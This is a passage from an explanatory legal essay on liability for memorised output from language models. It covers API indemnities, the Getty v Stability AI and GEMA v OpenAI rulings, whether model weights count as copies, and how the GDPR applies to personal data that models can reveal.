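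Microsoft can change the list of conditions, and normally gives developers six months to adopt a new requirement. Its *Summary of Changes* (2026) records November revisions to the wording on responsible use and output. A firm that met every condition when it launched its app may need to check the list again before relying on the promise.

### Who pays for the tutorial

Suppose the writing app runs on OpenAI's API, the interface through which developers send requests to its models. The author of the copied page sues the company that published the tutorial and wins €20,000. The publisher has no contract with OpenAI, whose indemnity protects the API customer, the writing-app firm. The publisher can recover the money only if that firm agreed in the app's terms to cover such losses.

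If the firm did make such a promise, it pays the company and then seeks reimbursement from OpenAI. OpenAI covers claims that its customer's "use or distribution" of output infringes. The author's claim was about the company's website, so OpenAI could argue that its promise doesn't cover it. OpenAI's promise would apply much more clearly if the author had sued the firm for delivering the copied passage to the company.

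Even then, OpenAI might rely on one of its exclusions. One takes into account what the customer's end users should have known, so the firm could lose its indemnity because an employee at another company failed to run a simple web search. Another excludes output used in combination with products OpenAI did not provide, such as the writing app. Read literally, this would exclude nearly every API customer, because the API is for building products. A court would probably look for a narrower reading that left the indemnity with some value.

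| What happened | Who probably bears the €20,000 |
|---|---|
| The author sued the company, and the app's terms offer no indemnity | The company |
| The author sued the company, and the app firm had promised an indemnity | The app firm, which may not recover the money from OpenAI |
| The author sued the app firm, and no exclusion applies | OpenAI |
| The author sued the app firm, which had not used a relevant filter | The app firm |
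| The employee used ChatGPT Enterprise directly and published the text unchanged | OpenAI |
| The employee used a free ChatGPT account | The company |

The author could also sue OpenAI directly. The firm might then have to compensate OpenAI, because the services agreement requires customers to indemnify OpenAI for claims related to their applications. The firm could reply that OpenAI's promise about output takes priority, since the service terms prevail if they conflict with the agreement. But that promise concerns claims about the customer's use, so the outcome is uncertain. Microsoft removes this problem for customers who meet its conditions by cancelling their usual duty to defend Microsoft against claims about output they use or distribute.

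### What a contract cannot settle

None of these contracts binds the author, who never signed one. OpenAI's terms give the customer ownership of the output, but OpenAI transfers only its own rights, "if any", and it had none in the copied page. An indemnity doesn't give the company permission to keep the tutorial online either, so a court could order the company to take the page down even if OpenAI paid all the damages.

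The author can still benefit from an indemnity, because a large provider can pay €20,000 and a small company may be unable to. But OpenAI and Anthropic both take control of the defence when they indemnify a customer, so an author who complained to a small company may end up facing the lawyers of a much larger one.

An indemnity also takes effect only when someone makes a claim, so the provider pays nothing if the author never finds the tutorial. Contracts therefore give providers less reason to prevent copying than the harm justifies, particularly for obscure pages whose authors are unlikely to search for copies.

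### Open weights and the missing defendant

A firm that runs an open-weight model may have no indemnity. Google's indemnity covers only models it has not released openly, and Google Cloud's list of protected services includes Gemini but not its open model, Gemma. This is true even if the firm runs an open model on Google's cloud, because Google disclaims all liability for models that come with separate terms, such as an open-source licence.

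Who runs the model may also affect the author's claim against the provider. When the provider hosts the model, its computers generate the copied answer, which is partly why the Munich court held OpenAI responsible. When the writing-app firm runs the weights, the provider doesn't generate the answer and may not know that the firm exists. The author can sue the firm or the company, but the claim against the provider may depend on whether the weights themselves contain a copy of the page.

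If the weights contain a copy of the page, the provider made that copy during training and distributed it with every download. The firm also acquired a copy when it downloaded the model, before anyone asked for a tutorial. The author could sue without waiting for the model to reproduce the page, and might ask a court to stop distribution of the whole model. If the weights don't contain a copy, the author must wait for an output and then pursue whoever produced or published it.

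### Getty Images against Stability AI

In the leading English case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights people can download. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK* that Getty dropped a central part of its claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

That left a claim of secondary infringement, which in English law includes importing or distributing an "article" that is an "infringing copy". Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. On this argument, Getty didn't need to show that anyone could extract a particular photograph from the model.

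The High Court rejected the claim in November 2025. It accepted that an article can be intangible, so weights could qualify, but held that an infringing copy must contain a copy, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. Sookman (2025), in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, quotes the judge's finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". The judge considered them the product of patterns the model had learnt, and held that it made no difference that Stability had copied Getty's pictures in producing them.

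The Munich court took almost the opposite approach to song lyrics. As CMS's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2026) explains, the court thought it irrelevant that the lyrics existed in the model only as probability values spread across many weights. It was enough that the model could produce recognisable lyrics in reply to a prompt.

The two decisions may conflict less than they seem. GEMA showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce the nine songs, while Getty mainly argued about how Stability had made its model. An English court that saw a language model reproduce a web page might find it harder to say that the weights contain only patterns. Still, the courts' reasons are hard to reconcile, because a memorised song is also a set of learnt patterns.

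On a separate trademark claim, the English judge came close to the Munich view. Some of Stable Diffusion's pictures had included Getty's watermark. According to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*, the judge held Stability responsible for them, not the user who typed the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data. Trademark law has different tests, so this doesn't settle who is responsible for a copied tutorial. But it shows that a court can reject the idea that a model is a copy and still hold the provider responsible for its output.

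In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the copyright point but refused to let Stability appeal on trademarks, as IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to argue its case before the Court of Appeal.

If Getty wins, a provider could avoid liability for importing a copy by offering its model only through a website. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability "imports" weights into the UK only when someone there downloads them. The weights behind its web-based version are on servers abroad, so using that version would presumably not count as importing them. The law would then discourage open release without making the model any less likely to copy its training data.

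### "Straightforward to extract"

American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorised, but they have rejected the broader argument that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data. Lemley, who co-wrote *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, formerly represented defendants in some of these cases, including Stability AI and Meta, but had no clients as of July 2026.

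Lemley and Cooper find the statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful because copyright law has not previously had to deal with stored information that might or might not produce a work when someone uses it. They expect courts to look at what the model does in practice and find a copy of a particular work only if it is "straightforward to extract". A model could then be a copy of a famous novel but not of a little-known one in its training data. They call this result "unsatisfying as a policy matter" and suggest changes to the law, but still think it the most likely outcome under current law.

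It is hard to decide whether a model contains a copy of a passage that it produces only occasionally. If the model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole passage about once in 194 attempts. Software could make that many attempts in minutes, but no ordinary user would. The Munich court found that Suno's model had memorised songs that took up to 176 identical prompts to retrieve, so a German court might find a copy where an American one would not.

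Whether a model's weights count as containing a copy of a work could also change after release. If researchers publish a better extraction method, a work that was hard to retrieve may become easy to retrieve from the same weights. A provider that hosts the model could respond with a new filter, but a provider that has released the weights cannot do this for people who have already downloaded them. Those people could then possess a copy of the work without having done anything further.

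Courts would also have to decide whose ability to extract the text counts. Extracting a page might be difficult through a chatbot with filters but easy for someone who has the weights and can read the probability of every token. If the test is ease of extraction, releasing the weights makes a model more likely to count as a copy. That seems partly right, since the text is easier to get. But a provider could then hide heavy memorisation behind a filter, while a more careful provider that published its weights would face greater legal risk.

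### Should the duty follow control or origin?

One view is that whoever controls the model when it reproduces private training data should be responsible. The writing-app firm chose to run the weights, and only it can check the answers or shut the model down. Holding the provider responsible for every later use could also stop universities and small organisations from releasing models, including those that publish their training data and so make copying easier to detect.

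The opposing view is that the duty should fall on whoever put the text into the training data. Here that was the provider, which also knew before release that it would lose control of the model afterwards. A manufacturer that can't recall its product usually has more reason to test it before sale. The provider's early precautions also protect everyone downstream. If 5,000 firms each spent €10,000 on an index of public web text, they would spend €50 million in total, and their filters would still miss anything the provider had obtained elsewhere.

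The EU's code of practice draws on both views by asking providers of open-source models for safeguards as well as a notice that infringing uses are prohibited. That notice might reach the firm's engineers, but it wouldn't have helped the employee, who did not intend to infringe. For released weights, safeguards must therefore consist mainly of work done before release, such as removing duplicates and testing for memorised passages.

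It seems fairest to hold the provider responsible for what it could have done before release, and the firm for what it can do afterwards. How much the firm can do depends partly on what the provider releases. Anyone who runs the weights can check each token as the model generates it, but they need an index of the training data to check it against. The Bloom filter that Ippolito and colleagues built for the Pile was 1.6 gigabytes. If a training set 20 times larger contained the same share of repeated sequences, its filter would need about 32 gigabytes, which a firm that can run a large model could easily download.

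A provider that published its weights with a filter for long exact copies of training data could fairly expect firms to use it. A firm that left the filter out to make its app faster would be mainly at fault for a copy the filter would have caught. If the provider kept both its data and any filter secret, the firm could check answers only against public text, and much more of the responsibility for a missed copy should stay with the provider.

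A developer who trains a model not to refuse requests and then republishes it should be responsible for the copying that those refusals would have stopped, such as reciting a recent novel on request. The server tutorial is different, because the original model would have produced the same passage.

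## When the copied text is personal data

The configuration file in the employee's tutorial might contain a comment with the name and private mobile number of the administrator who wrote it. That line would hardly matter in a copyright dispute, because nobody owns the copyright in a phone number, but it could be the only part of the file that worries the administrator.

### One reader can be enough

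A chatbot can do harm by revealing personal data to just one person. Suppose a woman has moved to escape a violent former partner, and he asks a chatbot where she lives. If the model has memorised her new address from a sports club's website, the harm is done as soon as he reads the answer. Similarly, an employer who learns about an applicant's illness from a chatbot can reject the applicant without telling anyone why. By contrast, a songwriter loses very little when a chatbot recites a song to one fan. Most of the damage comes later, if the fan publishes the lyrics, and a court can order the fan to take them down.

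A check before publication therefore comes too late. In the worked example of joint care, the company's web search prevented half of the remaining harm, but a search can't undo the disclosure of an address once the user has read it. The user may also be the person who shouldn't have the information. Useful precautions work before the user sees the answer, and only the provider and, to some extent, the application developer can take them.

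Rewording doesn't help either. Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but an address is just as dangerous in a new sentence. A filter built to catch copied passages would probably miss a phone number, which has about a dozen characters, whereas GitHub's Copilot compares about 150 with its index. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, instead recommends software that recognises personal data of any kind in an answer and disguises it. Such a filter may mistake a plumber's business number for a private one. A notice linking to the source would help the employee with a copied paragraph, but with personal data it could lead a stalker to a page with more information.

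### Controllers, processors and private users

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, even if it is public or wrong. It places most duties on the *controller*. CNIL's *AI system development* defines the controller as whoever decides the "why" and "how" of using the data. A *processor* handles data on a controller's behalf and only on its instructions. Organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers and must agree on who does what.

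According to CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), the provider is usually the controller for training because it decides what the model is for and which personal data goes into it. A provider that runs its own chatbot is normally the controller for the chatbot too.

The provider's role is less clear when it answers requests from another firm's writing app. It may be the firm's processor when it handles the employee's request, but the administrator's number is in the model because of a training decision the firm had no part in. The firm is normally a controller for what its app does, and the company becomes a controller when it puts the tutorial on its website. CNIL has promised separate guidance on how providers and the firms using their models should divide these duties. Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance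 agenda* lists how the GDPR applies to models containing personal data among the questions CNIL planned to clarify this year.

The GDPR does not apply to individuals acting for purely personal or household purposes. Someone who asks a chatbot for a neighbour's number and writes it in an address book has no duties under it. This exemption does not cover publishing the number on an open website. In the 2003 *Lindqvist* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who had written on a web page that a colleague had injured her foot and was working part-time on medical grounds.

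According to its preamble, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for private use, so a chatbot provider can't rely on its customers' exemption. The former partner who asks for the woman's address may have no duties under the GDPR, although stalking is a crime. Data protection law therefore gives little support to the view that private users are responsible.

### When a model counts as anonymous

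In September 2024, the Irish data protection regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data still contains any. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities must decide this model by model.

A model designed to provide information about people in its training data, such as one trained to mimic a particular person's voice, always contains personal data. Any other model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if the risks of someone extracting personal data directly from the model or obtaining it through prompts, "intentionally or not", are both "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Authorities must consider every method that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account its cost, the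 time it needs and the technology available.

The words "intentionally or not" mean that a provider can't dismiss accidental copying by blaming misuse. Because the test protects every person, a low average risk is not enough. If a model trained on text about 50 million people readily reveals the private details of one person in a million, it fails the test because it exposes 50 people.

The result also depends on who can use the model. The Board expects different levels of testing for a model that anyone can use and one that only a firm's employees can use. Output filters can make it harder to obtain data through prompts, but they don't stop someone who has the weights. The provider of an open-weight model therefore has fewer ways to pass.

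The provider has to demonstrate that its model is anonymous. If an authority can't confirm this from the provider's records, including its test results, it may conclude that the provider has failed in its duty to show compliance with the law. People whose personal data was copied therefore avoid one disadvantage that authors face in copyright disputes, where the provider holds most of the evidence. But the Board points out that a model that withstands one attack may still fail against another.

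A provider may still lawfully offer a model that is not anonymous if it has a legal basis for using the data. Providers often rely on "legitimate interest". To do so, they need a real and lawful purpose that they could not achieve in a less intrusive way, and people's rights must not outweigh it. Safeguards beyond the legal minimum, such as replacing names and email addresses in the training text with fake ones, can help the provider's case. If the training was unlawful, an authority can impose a fine or order the provider to delete part of the dataset. Where partial deletion is impossible, it can order the provider to delete the whole dataset or even the model, if this is proportionate.

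### The Hamburg authority's view

Five months before the Board's opinion, the data protection authority (DPA) of Hamburg, Germany, took a very different view, arguing in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model stores no personal data.

The authority's main argument is that the model learns only how tokens, or fragments of text, tend to follow one another. The software splits the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", but "Mü" can also be followed by "he" to form "Mühe", the German word for effort. The authority contrasts such fragments with a vehicle identification number, which points to one car and so to its owner.

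The argument seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to a printed page, where no single letter identifies Mia Müller but the order of the letters does. A model that reliably produces her name followed by her phone number has kept that order. The Board's opinion says that information can relate to a person even if only software can reveal the connection. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) similarly argues that the GDPR continues to apply after training because models memorise personal data. The Munich court used much the same reasoning for song lyrics.

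The Hamburg authority also doubts that extraction is a realistic way to identify people. It says that models typically reproduce personal data only under targeted attacks, which need expertise and may be illegal in Germany. One research team reported spending $200 on such an attack, but the authority replied that this covered only the queries, not the researchers' time or the work of comparing the results with nine terabytes of text. It adds that without access to the training data, which is rarely public, nobody can confirm that an answer came from it.

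The last point is fair for researchers, because a model can invent a plausible phone number, but a stalker can test a number by dialling it. The argument would also encourage secrecy, since a provider could reduce its own duties by hiding its training data, which would make leaks harder to prove. Ordinary prompts also sometimes produce memorised text, although the experiments that showed this counted all memorised text, not just personal data.

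The Hamburg view has a practical advantage. If a model contains personal data, a firm that merely keeps a copy of the weights may be processing information about many strangers, even if it uses the model only to sort invoices. VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data*, a law firm's post, offers a compromise. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone, so whether data protection law applies depends on whether people are reasonably likely to use such a prompt in a given application. The law might then not cover the invoice sorter, but it would cover a people-search service running the same weights.

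CNIL reaches a similar result through different reasoning. It accepts that the GDPR may not apply to the use of a whole system if the protections around the model, including filters, are strong enough, users can't access the model itself, and the system withstands test attacks. The Board says national authorities should take "utmost account" of its opinion, so its view now carries more weight than Hamburg's.

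### What a firm must check before using another company's model

Under the Hamburg view, a provider's unlawful use of personal data to train a model does not affect the writing-app firm's right to use that model. The firm should still choose a provider that protects against extraction, and add its own filters if it runs the model itself.

If the model contains personal data, the Board expects the firm to make an "appropriate assessment" of whether the provider developed it lawfully. The assessment should cover where the data came from, whether any of it came from a data breach, and whether a court or an authority has found an infringement. It should be more thorough if the firm's use of the model creates greater risks for the people in the training data.

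Lawyers were discussing such a duty even before the Board's opinion. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* warns that examining a model's training would take considerable effort. Much of that effort would be wasted when the training data is undisclosed. A firm deploying such a model can look up rulings and ask for the provider's test results, but it can't inspect the sources, so it will often have to rely on the provider's assurances. That seems acceptable for a writing assistant but less so for an app that answers questions about named people.

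A firm that trains a model on its own documents has more to check. CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on public text and then on medical reports with the patients' names replaced. In tests, simple prompts extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can then assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract and protect the model accordingly, or it can test stronger attacks to find out. Because the hospital chose the reports, it has to settle this question itself.

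### What a person can demand, and from whom

The administrator can ask a controller for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and can have errors corrected. In some circumstances, the administrator can also object to the use of the data or have it deleted. The controller to contact depends on where the number is.

| Where the number is | Whom to ask |
|---|---|
| The training data or the model | The provider |
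| Documents that the app firm added for the model to search | The app firm |
| The published tutorial | The company |
| The original web page | Whoever runs the website |

CNIL warns that people may think a model has memorised their data when the data in its answer came from a web search or an added collection of documents.

The right of access is one of the few legal ways an outsider can make a provider search its undisclosed data. CNIL says that the provider may have to hand over extracts from the training set, while protecting trade secrets and other people's rights. But the provider may reply that it cannot identify the administrator in billions of pages, and it doesn't have to keep identifying details just to answer such requests. The administrator can then help by sending a username or the address of the web page, but this works only if the administrator knows or can guess which page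 the provider collected. According to CNIL's *AI and GDPR*, developers must inform people if a model might memorise their data, but the administrator can't learn which page to name from a general notice on a provider's website.

Finding the number in the model is harder still. CNIL says that a provider may ask people to supply the prompts they think reveal their data, so the administrator would have to carry out a small extraction attack. Google Cloud's terms forbid its business customers from doing much the same thing. If the model reveals the number once in 200 attempts, someone who tries 20 times has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it. The model may also invent a number, which isn't evidence of memorisation. If the provider can't rule out memorisation, CNIL recommends that it say so.

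Even a successful request may not remove the number from the model. Methods for removing text from a trained model are unreliable, so the provider has to retrain it or filter its answers. CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy but accepts that the cost can be disproportionate. It says a provider could normally refuse to remove a public figure's data from a large model, but a company whose insurance model reveals the details of someone's claim should normally find a solution.

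A provider has one month to respond to a request, or up to three if the request is complex. If the next retraining is later than that, CNIL suggests using a filter. It prefers a general filter to a list of people who have objected, because such a list could change the model's answers in ways that help an attacker work out who is on it.

Data is harder to delete from a model once people have downloaded it. A provider can supply a corrected version, and CNIL suggests contracts that require customers to use it, but other people may already have built new models from the old one. A CNIL tool traces which open models were built from which others. It might help the administrator find models that got the number from an earlier one, but someone would still have to correct each of them.

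These rights mostly help after a leak, but the woman hiding from her former partner needs protection before one. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission is the regulator. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme it runs to identify risks before a product's launch. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated December 4, reports recent discussions with several global companies about AI agents and model training.

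### Changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Under one change, data would not necessarily have been personal even if someone could use it to identify an individual. Providers could have used this to argue that their models contain no personal data. The member states rejected this change when they agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

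They also supported a new article that would expressly allow developers to rely on legitimate interest, without asking for consent, when they develop and operate AI. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that providers often do this already, but that its legality has been disputed. The campaign group noyb, in *AI*, calls the change "digital expropriation". It is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The new article would make it easier to justify training on the administrator's page, but it would not give the provider a general right to reveal the number to users.

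### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it required the photo-app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures. The case was about misleading users, not anything the models revealed. In 2023 the agency opened an investigation into OpenAI that covered its handling of personal data.

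Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) described the Hamburg finding as controversial and part of an international debate. California has since taken a position closer to the Board's. Under its privacy law, since January 2025, personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. But the law excludes much information that is lawfully public, and its right to deletion covers only what a business collected from the person concerned. A number that a provider copied from the administrator's public web page could fall outside the law for both reasons. The GDPR, by contrast, has no general exception for public information.

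### Which view the law supports

European data protection law supports the provider view on what goes into a model and the divided view on what happens afterwards. The provider must justify using the administrator's page, test whether the model reveals the number, and keep records showing that it did both. The writing-app firm must check the model it uses and take responsibility for its own app. The company must have a good reason to publish the number. It has less excuse for publishing it than for publishing a copied paragraph, because anyone reading the tutorial can see that a name and a mobile number belong to someone.

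The standard for each of them is closer to reasonable care than to strict liability. CNIL says that if someone extracts personal data from a model, the provider must consider whether this is a data breach and, if people are at risk, report it within 72 hours. But the provider may not be at fault if it had tested the model properly and responded correctly, and the extraction relied on an unforeseeable new technique. A provider that never tested its model could not use this defence.

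Under the rules on compensation, if several controllers are responsible for harm caused by the same use of data, the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that controller can recover the others' shares. A controller avoids paying only if it proves that it was not responsible in any way. The administrator may still face a dispute over whether training the model and publishing the tutorial were the same use of data. If a court treats them as separate, the administrator might recover from the company for the publication but need a second claim against the provider for revealing the number to the employee.
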